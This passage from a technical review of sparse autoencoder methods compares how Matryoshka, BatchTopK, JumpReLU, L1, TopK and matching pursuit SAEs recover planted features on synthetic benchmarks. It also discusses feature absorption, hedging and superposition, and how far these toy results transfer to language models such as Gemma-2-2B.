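| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.976 | 0.789 |
| L1 | 20 | 0.578 | 0.583 | 0.853 | 0.750 |

At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 and MCC but ranks third of the four on explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly tied, and L1 is last on every score. The standard deviation across seeds is below 0.006 for every entry, so the larger gaps are not training noise. All five seeds used the same synthetic model, though, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the scores would vary between models.

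The Matryoshka SAE's lead depends on the L0. Its F1 is 0.15 above the flat SAEs at an L0 of 25 but only about 0.04 above them at 20, where BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than the Matryoshka SAE. If each SAE uses the better of these two settings, the lead over JumpReLU is about 0.055. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the flat SAEs' better results at 20 to absorption, which lowers the L0 that an SAE needs, so an L0 of 25 gives it more active latents than it needs.

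The Matryoshka SAE's lower explained variance may not be a weakness. Chanin's perfect oracle omits about nine active features per input, each with a squared strength of about 20, for an error of roughly 180. The published lengths of the activation vectors imply a total variance of about 790, so the oracle would explain about 77%, give or take two points. The Matryoshka SAE is close to that figure, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU are slightly above it, possibly because they mix pieces of the omitted features into their latents.

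### Parents that almost never fire alone

The published settings imply that parents in SynthSAEBench-16k rarely fire alone, because siblings are mutually exclusive and their target rates are high.

This calculation assumes that the generator rescales its power law linearly to the range from 0.4 to 0.0005. The root with rank 64 has a target rate of 0.048, and its four children have target rates of 0.018 each, or 0.072 in total. Mutually exclusive children cannot reach these targets, because their combined rate cannot exceed the root's. With the benchmark's corrections, the program draws each child with probability 0.80 when the root fires, and at least one child is drawn 99.8% of those times. The children's targets add up to more than the parent's for all but about a dozen of the 128 roots and for most parents further down. As a check, the same calculation gives about 34 active features per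 input in total and about 25 among the first 4,096, which match the published figures.

These settings strongly favor absorption. The first 4,096 features are all in trees: the 128 roots, their 512 children, the 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 of the 8,192 great-grandchildren. If each latent included the directions of all its feature's ancestors, one latent could represent a whole branch, and about eight active latents per input could replace 25.

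This fully absorbed dictionary would have an MCC of about 0.58. Its latents would have a similarity of 1 to the roots, 0.71 to the children, 0.58 to the grandchildren and 0.5 to the great-grandchildren. The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs score about 0.75, so they are well short of full absorption. The L1 SAEs score close to 0.58, but a dictionary of blurred directions could get the same score without any absorption.

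### Precision, recall and dead latents

As L0 rises, recall rises and precision falls. Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If each latent stands for a different one of the first 4,096 features, about 25 of which are active, then at least 20 firings must be false at an L0 of 45, and the SAE must miss at least 10 active features at an L0 of 15. Only an L0 near 25 allows both high precision and high recall, and even there the best F1 is about 0.88.

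Better detection is possible with the same data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using two million activation vectors labelled with the features that fired. A probe takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a vector and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. They chose each threshold to maximise F1. On average, the probes had a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974. Their accuracy was 0.9998, but the features are so rare that a probe that never fired would be right about 99.4% of the time.

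An SAE's encoder has the same form as a set of probes, a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so an encoder with an F1 of about 0.97 exists for these data, but SAE training doesn't find it. Only the probes had labels, so the gap reflects the difficulty of learning without labels as well as any flaw in the SAEs' design.

Matryoshka SAEs lose quality at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents increases for BatchTopK SAEs, and more sharply for Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still fire, but so rarely that they count as dead, which suggests that training settled in a poor local minimum. A separate auxiliary loss for each prefix reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. L1 SAEs had no dead latents as long as the L1 penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

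### What changes when the settings change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied one property of the synthetic model at a time and trained every SAE at an L0 of 25, except when they changed the firing rates. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best F1 and MCC in almost every case.

**Superposition.** As the number of dimensions fell from 1,536 to 256, explained variance fell for all four kinds of SAE.

Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance, slightly lowered F1, and had mixed effects on MCC. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs improve reconstruction by merging correlated features. Explained variance did not rise for Matryoshka SAEs, apparently because of dead latents. Changing the number of shared random numbers from 1 to 100 had almost no effect.

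The correlation test also covered a narrower range than its settings, which went up to two and a half times the standard correlation weights. The generator shrinks all the weights whenever the shared numbers would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features, this happens once the weights are about 1.3 times their standard size, and any larger setting produces the same correlations. At that limit, the shared numbers account for about 40% of the variance on average, compared with 25% in the standard version. The benchmark has therefore not shown how strong correlations affect the results.

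Scaling down every feature's base firing rate by the same factor, and reducing the SAEs' L0 in proportion, left the ranking broadly the same.

On the deeper, narrower trees, Matryoshka SAEs were again best on F1 and MCC despite poor explained variance. L1 SAEs did poorly on every metric, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between.

Both versions of the benchmark have 128 roots, which may favour Matryoshka SAEs. Their prefixes have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the first boundary falls exactly between the roots and their children, where the nested loss protects the roots best. Testing with 50 or 300 roots would show how much of the Matryoshka SAE's lead comes from this match between the number of roots and the size of the first prefix.

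L1 SAEs have the best MCC only when feature strengths vary widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, while keeping average strengths between 4 and 5. This lowered every SAE's F1 and raised its MCC. At the high end, explained variance also fell, and the L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why. Merging a parent feature with its child increases the loss more when strengths vary widely, and L1 SAEs may benefit most from this because they otherwise have the worst directions, but nobody has tested this explanation.

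Some of the fall in F1 comes from the generator replacing negative strengths with zero. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about 31% of a root's strengths are zero, and a root at zero deactivates its whole tree. At most about 17 of the usual 25 features are then active, but the SAEs still had an L0 of 25, so some of their activations had to be false positives. This ablation therefore changes both the number of active features and the spread of strengths, and their effects are hard to separate.

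### Where the missing score goes

An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot represent all 16,384 features, but the perfect oracle still scores 1 on F1 and MCC because both are computed only over the latents that exist. The shortage matters because it rewards feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want methods that recover features cleanly despite the shortage, which SAEs for language models also face, so they don't regard this as a confound.

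Their experiments don't separate the losses due to hedging, absorption and superposition noise, but some rough limits are possible.

Superposition noise affects both the SAEs and the probes, yet the probes reach an F1 of 0.974. So noise alone need not lower a linear detector's F1 by more than about 0.03, whereas the best SAE loses 0.12. Noise could still hurt the SAEs indirectly by making the right directions harder to learn.

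Hedging towards omitted children should have a small effect on MCC. About 1,700 of the 2,048 grandchildren have four children that the SAE has no room for, and one of these is active almost every time the grandchild is. If the children are equally common and as strong as their parent, the best single direction for a grandchild and its four children has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the grandchild. This would lower the MCC of an otherwise perfect dictionary by about 0.04. The nested loss in a Matryoshka SAE adds further hedging.

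Absorption could lower MCC by much more, since a fully absorbed dictionary would score 0.58. Of the three, only absorption could by itself explain the flat SAEs' MCC of about 0.75. But training could also have produced blurred directions for other reasons, as it did in Plascencia's test, where L1 SAEs recovered nothing even without a hierarchy.

Chanin provides some indirect evidence of hedging. He tested how well simple classifiers could detect the omitted features from a few of an SAE's latents. Across 35 SAEs, the classifiers tended to do worse on SAEs with a higher F1, with a rank correlation of −0.58 when they used four latents. One would expect this if mixing omitted features into the latents makes them less accurate detectors of their own features. But L0 also differs between these SAEs, and a higher L0 could both lower F1 and give the classifiers more information.

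Two ablations missing from the published ones would give a more direct answer. Removing the trees while keeping the firing rates the same would show how much the hierarchy hurts SAE performance, and training SAEs with 16,384 latents would show how much the shortage of latents hurts it.

A better encoder can recover some of the lost score. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from the benchmark's developers, describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude tried to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude found a dictionary learning algorithm in a 2010 paper, turned it into an encoder and combined it with the Matryoshka loss, which improved performance by a few percentage points. According to the post, nobody had yet verified whether the improvements carry over to language models.

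### A test in which most SAEs recovered almost nothing

A second large test produced much lower scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features do not form a tree, and they fire independently. Each input has 20 active features on average, with strengths that vary moderately around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active per input.

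In one version, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In the other, firing rates range from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

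The data has no tree, so neither absorption nor any other effect of hierarchy can explain these failures. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since three of four SAEs already fail on independent features. That conclusion doesn't follow for SynthSAEBench-16k, which has trees and correlations but much less interference.

One way to compare the tests is by the apparent strength of a silent feature, which is about a fifth of normal strength in SynthSAEBench-16k. In general, this fraction is about $\sqrt{k/D}$ for $k$ active features in $D$ dimensions:

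| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active per input | Apparent strength of a silent feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | L1 SAEs recovered the features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | MCC of 0.60 to 0.79 at an L0 of 25 |
| Plascencia, no hierarchy | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.35 | L1 SAEs failed |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK succeeded, three others failed |

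Recovery gets worse as this interference increases, although the tests also differ in other ways. TopK succeeded in the most crowded setting, so the features were still recoverable and interference can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves training less room to find alternative solutions because it fixes the number of active latents for every input. The number of active features in their data varies, so this constraint would help even though it doesn't match how the data were made.

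Rare features also explain part of the 7–9% figure. In the version with varying rates, about half of the features have rates below the lowest target rate in SynthSAEBench-16k. The most frequent 8% account for more than half of all firings, so an SAE that learns only these can reconstruct much of the data.

The scores also cover different sets of features. Korznikov and colleagues look for a matching latent for every planted feature, so a missing feature lowers the SAE's score. MCC on SynthSAEBench-16k covers only as many features as the SAE has latents and leaves out the other 12,288. Scoring those features as zero would lower the Matryoshka SAE's MCC from 0.79 to about 0.20.

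Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and the ranking came out very differently from that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The table gives the average similarity between true features and their closest latents:

| SAE | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

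The Matryoshka SAE is last here. The two studies probably used dictionaries of very different sizes. If the average covers all 16,384 features, an SAE with 4,096 latents couldn't exceed about 0.5, even if every latent were an equal blend of four features, so the TopK SAE must have been much wider. Its explained variance of 0.897 at $k = 20$ also suggests a wider dictionary, since the SAEs with 4,096 latents reached only about 0.79 at that L0. Korznikov and colleagues describe their earlier dictionaries as 32 times as wide as the activation vectors. That ratio would give 24,576 latents here, more than the number of planted features.

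The values of $k$ are also either below or above the true L0 of 34, never equal to it, and the Matryoshka SAE may have had different prefixes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train a TopK SAE, which was the best method in the other study. The Matryoshka SAE's lead is therefore established only for narrow dictionaries whose first prefix matches the number of roots. Training all five kinds of SAE at several widths, with an L0 near the true value, would show whether the lead holds more widely.

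## Why does matching pursuit win one synthetic test and lose another?

Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) had the best explained variance and the worst F1 in the SynthSAEBench comparison. On a small planted tree, however, they were the only SAEs that recovered both the hierarchy and the overlap between siblings. The two tests differ in how much the features interfere, how many latents the SAE has, and when its encoder stops.

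### Choosing latents one at a time

An MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. It finds the active latents with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 for signal processing and that Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The encoder keeps track of a residual, the part of the activation vector that it has not yet reconstructed. At the start the residual $r_0$ is the whole vector $a$. Each step then finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, sets the latent's activation to that dot product, and subtracts its contribution:

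$$j_t = \arg\max_j \; w_j \cdot r_t \qquad\qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{j_t}$$

For example, suppose the dictionary is $\{p, c\}$ and the input is $1.5p + 1.2c$. The encoder picks $p$ at strength 1.5, which leaves $1.2c$. It then picks $c$ at strength 1.2, and nothing is left.

Costa and colleagues stop the encoder when the residual's length falls below 0.05, or when further steps no longer change which latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a simpler version that always takes $k$ steps, like a TopK SAE that chooses its latents one at a time. Training minimises the squared length of the final residual, with no sparsity penalty.

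After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, and its squared length has fallen by the square of that latent's activation, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a ReLU SAE has no such guarantee, because it can't add latents beyond those its encoder activates. The guarantee for MP-SAEs assumes directions of length 1, which the SAELens implementation does not enforce. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a 2025 post, Chanin found that the lengths drifted below 1 in his sparser MP-SAEs. A latent of length 0.9 removes only 81% of the residual's component along its direction.

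### Conditional orthogonality

Costa and colleagues designed the method for a particular arrangement of features, which they call conditional orthogonality. Give each feature $i$ a level $\ell(i)$ in the hierarchy. A set of directions is conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

This definition requires features on different levels to be perpendicular but lets features on the same level overlap by any amount. It follows Park and colleagues, who reported that language models represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level often overlap. For example, "Lily" and "Mary" could have similar directions, but both would be perpendicular to "female name".

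Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because subtracting the parent leaves the child's part unchanged, so the encoder only has to tell the siblings apart in what remains. However, the algorithm guarantees only that the residual is perpendicular to the latest latent, which is much weaker than conditional orthogonality. A later step can reintroduce a component along an earlier latent, though Costa and colleagues report that in practice the residual stays nearly perpendicular to all the latents chosen so far.

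### The test that matching pursuit won

Costa and colleagues adapted the small tree of Bussmann and colleagues. The adapted tree has 20 features in 20 dimensions, with 11 features at the top level, three of which have three children each. The three with children each fire on 20% of inputs, and the other eight each fire on 5%. Top-level features are mutually exclusive and their rates add up to 1, so exactly one fires on every input. Each child fires with probability 0.2 when its parent does, and siblings are mutually exclusive, so an input has one or two active features, 1.36 on average. Their strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25.

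The generator starts with perpendicular directions and then makes siblings similar by mixing a little of each into the others:

$$d_i \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\, d_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

The sum includes only the siblings of feature $i$, so parents and children stay perpendicular. The program then rescales $d_i$ to length one. Costa and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ to give cosine similarities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between siblings.

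They trained L1, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs for 15,000 steps of 200 vectors each. They tuned the first three to the true L0 of 1.36, while the MP-SAE used the residual rule. Two errors measure the result. Flat MSE compares the learned similarities within a level with the planted ones, and hierarchical MSE measures unwanted similarity between levels. Costa and colleagues plot the medians over 10 runs without printing the values, and describe individual runs in words:

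| Similarity between siblings | L1 and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absorb parents | avoids absorption in some runs, with negative overlap between siblings | exact recovery |
| 0.3 | absorb parents, keep part of the sibling overlap | inconsistent, misses the sibling overlap | exact recovery |
| 0.6 | keep part of the sibling overlap, mainly among children | misses the sibling overlap | keeps the hierarchy and part of the sibling overlap |
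| 0.9 | keep some overlap among children | poor | keeps the hierarchy, but uses one child latent per parent |

The collapse at similarity 0.9 makes sense because a single latent pointing between three siblings this similar captures 93% of their squared length. The negative overlap in the Matryoshka SAE is the same effect that feature hedging produced in Chanin's test with two mutually exclusive children. At similarity 0, two of the four Matryoshka runs that Costa and colleagues show failed completely, which suggests that the nested loss finds the planted tree less reliably than it appears to in the published heatmaps.

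BatchTopK absorbed parents here even though its limit matched the true average L0. In the earlier 12-feature experiment, the limit was slightly too low, so it could have forced absorption. The limit still puts some pressure on the SAE to absorb in this test, because a batch of 200 inputs has 272 active features on average, give or take 7, and about half the batches have more active features than the SAE can use.

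The result is strong evidence that an MP-SAE can recover a hierarchy, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The data contain no noise and the learned latents matched the planted features one to one, so a near-zero residual is an almost perfect sign that the encoder has found every active feature. Siblings overlap but never fire together, so any two features active on the same input are perpendicular. If overlapping siblings did fire together, the encoder would overestimate the activation of the first one it selected. For two siblings with a similarity of 0.3 and strengths of 1, two steps would give activations of 1.3 and 0.91.

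### Greedy selection can also absorb

Suppose an MP-SAE has the absorbed dictionary from the two-feature example, $p$ and the diagonal $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. On the input $p + c$, the dot products are 1 for $p$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the diagonal, so the encoder picks the diagonal and stops because the residual is zero. On the input $p$, they are 1 and 0.71, so the encoder picks $p$ and stops. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the parent's latent never fires on a child input.

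Tied weights prevented this in the flat SAEs, but they don't help here because an MP-SAE selects only the best-matching latent at each step. The first step selects the diagonal latent instead of the parent's latent, and by the second step the parent latent's dot product with the residual is zero.

Partial absorption works differently in an MP-SAE. A flat SAE can reconstruct the child input exactly with $p$ and $c + \mu p$ for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Matching pursuit can't, because its first step takes too much of the child's latent. With fixed strengths, the squared error on a child input is:

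| Share $\mu$ of the parent in the child's latent | Flat SAE | MP-SAE, one step | MP-SAE, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two encoder steps, the planted and absorbed dictionaries both reconstruct the activations exactly, and the dictionaries between them have higher error. Training should therefore converge to whichever of the two it starts near. With only one step, the error keeps falling from the planted dictionary to the absorbed one, so training favors absorption in an MP-SAE with too few steps, just as it does in a TopK SAE with too few latents.

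Costa and colleagues' settings break the tie in favour of the planted dictionary. Feature strengths vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, so on a typical child input the diagonal leaves a residual about 0.25 long, five times the length at which the encoder may stop. The diagonal would meet the stopping rule on only about 16% of child inputs. The planted dictionary leaves no residual, and no sparsity penalty offsets this advantage. This difference probably explains much of the MP-SAE's success on the small tree, but nobody has tested that by repeating the experiment with fixed strengths or a limit of one step.

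Costa and colleagues also found that, on vision models and a small language model, MP-SAE dictionaries had more overlap between latents than those of standard SAEs, but the latents active on the same input overlapped less. They interpret this as a sign of conditional orthogonality. An absorbed dictionary would show the same pattern too, since $p$ and the diagonal have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and never fire together.

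### The test that matching pursuit lost

On SynthSAEBench-16k, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained MP-SAEs with 4,096 latents under the same conditions as the other SAEs:

| Steps per input | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| 20 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.827 |

With 25 steps, the MP-SAE's explained variance was 4 points above that of the best other SAE, but its F1 was about half that of the Matryoshka SAE. MP-SAEs also reconstructed well but learned poor features on the deeper trees and at lower firing rates. They had no dead latents in any setting.

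The MP-SAE's explained variance is suspiciously high, since the perfect oracle would explain only about 77%. It has about as many active latents as the oracle, so its latents must also be reconstructing parts of the 12,288 features that the oracle omits.

When the superposition test reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, the MP-SAEs were the only SAEs whose explained variance rose, but their MCC and F1 dropped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit superposition noise by using accidental overlaps between directions to shrink the residual without learning the features. They also scaled the training data with the number of dimensions, so the SAEs in 256 dimensions had about half as many vectors as those in 768. Less data could lower MCC and F1, but it is unlikely to explain the better reconstruction.

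A rough calculation shows why more superposition would help. Suppose the encoder has already found the features it represents and the residual points in a random direction. The best match among 4,096 random latents has a cosine similarity of about $3.6/\sqrt{D}$ with it, so one more step removes about $13/D$ of the residual's squared length:

| Dimensions | Share removed by one extra step | Share removed by ten extra steps |
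|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5% | 41% |
| 768 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 1,536 | 0.9% | 8% |

None of these extra latents corresponds to a feature present in the input. At 768 dimensions, ten of them would add 3 to 4 points to the explained variance, and training could add more by turning latents towards the omitted features. An ordinary encoder gains less because it selects all its latents from the original activation vector and can't match each one to what the earlier latents leave unexplained.

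Taking a fixed number of steps makes false firings hard to avoid. The lengths of the activation vectors imply that the number of active features varies by roughly ten between inputs, yet the encoder takes 25 steps on every input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and had not been shown to improve results. On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin had found that the fixed version reconstructed slightly better than one with a stopping rule based on the residual, and trained more than three times faster. That comparison didn't measure false firings, which can be identified only when the true features are known.

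### Comparing the two tests

| | Costa and colleagues | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 20 in 20 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Active features per input | 1 or 2 | about 34 on average |
| Overlap between parent and child | none | random, typically 0.04 |
| Parent with children fires alone | 40% of its firings | almost never, for most parents |
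| Encoder stops | when the residual is below 0.05 | after a fixed number of steps |
| Scores | similarities between directions | MCC, F1, explained variance |

The choice of scores can't explain the different results. On the small tree with similarities of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE matched the planted directions and activations exactly, so it would also score 1 on MCC and F1. The correct dictionary leaves no error on that tree, so optimizing reconstruction favors recovering the planted features. On SynthSAEBench-16k, even a perfect dictionary of 4,096 features leaves a large residual. False latents can reduce that residual, so reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse.

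Only the effect of superposition has been tested directly, by changing the number of dimensions. That test doesn't separate interference between represented features from the shortage of latents, because at every setting 12,288 features had no latent. An MP-SAE with 16,384 latents would have fewer leftovers to fit, so comparing it with the narrow one would show how much the shortage matters. Nobody has reported this comparison, or results on a version of the small tree in which parents and children overlap.

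Absorption is another possible cause, though this is a conjecture. Chanin suggested it after his MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2b scored worse on absorption than standard SAEs. He reasoned that absorption improves reconstruction at a given L0, so an encoder that absorbs more should also reconstruct better. The settings of SynthSAEBench-16k strongly favour absorption, and a fully absorbed dictionary would need only about eight of the 25 steps, leaving 17 to fit omitted features. The low uniqueness is also consistent with absorption. With 25 steps, about 700 of the 4,096 latents duplicate another latent's best match, as would happen if the latents for child features pointed mostly at the parent features. But ordinary duplicates would have the same effect, and the benchmark doesn't report recall separately for parent features. Any absorption is also incomplete, since the MCC of 0.69 is well above the 0.58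 of a fully absorbed dictionary.

Some evidence suggests that encoding in several steps is not harmful in itself. The SAE that Claude developed in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* refines its activations over a few steps, which, together with several other changes, raised F1 on the benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. With more than three refinement steps, explained variance kept rising but the latents no longer tracked the true features well. In the same post, a decoder trained on the true activations of 4,096 features reached an MCC of only about 0.87, so the shortage of latents lowers this score even when the encoder is perfect. The MP-SAE scored much lower, at 0.69, so its encoder, or the dictionary it learns through that encoder, must account for much of the gap.

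## How far do toy results transfer to language models?

Toy results can match language-model results in which methods perform best, how large the effects are, or what mechanism produces them. Matching rankings are the weakest evidence of transfer, because the same method can perform best on two tests for different reasons. The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for absorption, because researchers can test for it in language models using spelling, where the answers are known.

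### Absorption in the first-letter test

Every word that starts with S is a child of the feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues used this hierarchy to test SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at the new word. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They then compared the probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it.

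None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes' F1. At a low L0, the first-letter latents were precise but missed many words, and raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the results varied a lot between letters. SynthSAEBench-16k shows the same trade-off, and its best SAE is also well behind the probes.

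Low recall alone does not prove absorption, since a latent could also miss words because its threshold is too high. The case of "short" is better evidence. The latent for that word had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main S-latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time, this one had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. As in the four-feature toy model, the parent's latent does not fire, and the child's latent contributes the parent's direction instead. They report absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

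In the two-feature toy example, the parent and child are equally strong, and the absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent. The similarity in the language model is only 0.12. If the probe points along the parent, the rest of the latent's direction is about eight times as long as its parent component. Some of the rest probably belongs to other concepts connected with the word. SynthSAEBench-16k has no pair this unequal, because its average strengths all lie between 4 and 5.

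A child eight times as strong as its parent changes two toy predictions. Absorption saves 0.94 of the parent's L1 penalty on each child input, compared with 0.59 when the strengths are equal, so the incentive to absorb is larger than in most toys. A Matryoshka SAE can also more easily learn a merged latent before the parent's. With a one-latent prefix and equal strengths, the child must be present in more than half of the parent's firings for this to happen, but at a ratio of eight, about 1.5% is enough. Chanin thought this might never happen in a language model, but the ratio, at least, seems realistic. The word "short" is probably too rare among S-words to reach that frequency, but a word as common as "she" might.

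Bussmann and colleagues found a case based on meaning rather than spelling in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In a flat SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had a latent for each name, but its female-names latent still fired on them. This fits the toy account, in which the parent latent stops firing on a child feature once the child gets its own latent. But it is one example that they picked as an illustration, and they report no ablation to show that the model relies on the female part of the "Lily" latent.

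### How large is the Matryoshka advantage?

Bussmann and colleagues ran a larger comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens and compared them with six other kinds of SAE. They scored absorption with the first-letter test, looking for words on which the first-letter latents fail and a latent for the particular word takes over. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

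| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The gap in absorption goes the way the small trees predicted, and at tenfold it is too large to dismiss as a quirk of training. Decoder directions also overlapped less in the Matryoshka SAEs, as the toy results predicted. Latents that have absorbed the same parent share part of its direction, so less absorption should mean less overlap.

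The Matryoshka SAE also loses a similar amount of explained variance on real and synthetic activations. It explains 2 points less than BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 points less on SynthSAEBench-16k at an L0 of 25. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the SAEs differ in width and the unexplained part of a real activation could include things that no generator produces. The lower explained variance may also have little effect on the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with Matryoshka SAEs as with the others at larger L0 values.

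The levels of absorption are harder to compare. Flat SAEs absorbed the parent completely in the simplest toy but had an absorption rate of 0.49 on Gemma-2-2B. One likely reason is that the SAE has no latent for many words, so nothing can absorb "starts with S" on those words, while the toy models give every child a latent. Firing strengths that vary between inputs would also make some absorption partial, and a parent latent that still fires weakly may not count as absorbed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no absorption rate for SynthSAEBench-16k. Running the first-letter procedure on its planted parents, with the known firings as labels, could put the synthetic and Gemma results on one scale.

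Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As dictionary size grew, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all of the feature measures, while the other kinds of SAE often got worse. This agrees with the toy account, in which a wider flat SAE has more child latents that can absorb a parent.

### Hedging without known directions

Hedging is harder to detect in a language model because nobody knows the parent feature's pure direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, who named the error, studied it in SAEs trained on both toy models and language models, and concluded that it is worse in narrower SAEs. Their balance Matryoshka SAE provides another test. If short prefixes cause hedging and long ones cause absorption, an intermediate weighting should beat both a flat SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and on Gemma-2-2B it did so on three measures.

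The best weights in the toy are similar to the best weights on Gemma-2-2B, but the best weights in the toy depended on how often the child features fired, and nobody knows those rates for a real model. The Gemma result also rests on small differences between similar SAEs, and one of its three measures, targeted probe perturbation, has since failed an audit.

### Do the methods rank the same way?

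Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench results transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five findings from them. Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct less well, and matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but learn worse features. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost equally well, supervised probes beat SAEs, and changing L0 trades precision against recall.

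All five findings were known before the benchmark existed, so they are weaker support than predictions made in advance. The near-tie is also partly due to tuning, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several JumpReLU training settings to work better on synthetic data. The first finding depends on the dictionary, since the Matryoshka SAE came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with what were probably much wider SAEs.

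The matching pursuit result has the best independent support. In his 2025 post on training MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found better reconstruction but more absorption than in standard SAEs. Cao and colleagues then compared four kinds of SAE, each with about 24,000 latents, on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They used the first-letter measures of absorption and splitting, and an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires. They plot most scores without printing them, so the table gives only the order:

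| SAE | Absorption and splitting | Automated interpretability | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | more than Matryoshka | close to Tree SAE, slightly lower at an L0 of 80 | worse than Tree SAE |
| Matryoshka | little | high | worse than Tree SAE |
| Tree SAE | about as little as Matryoshka | about equal to Matryoshka | second best |
| MP-SAE | more than TopK | lowest, and falls as L0 rises | best |

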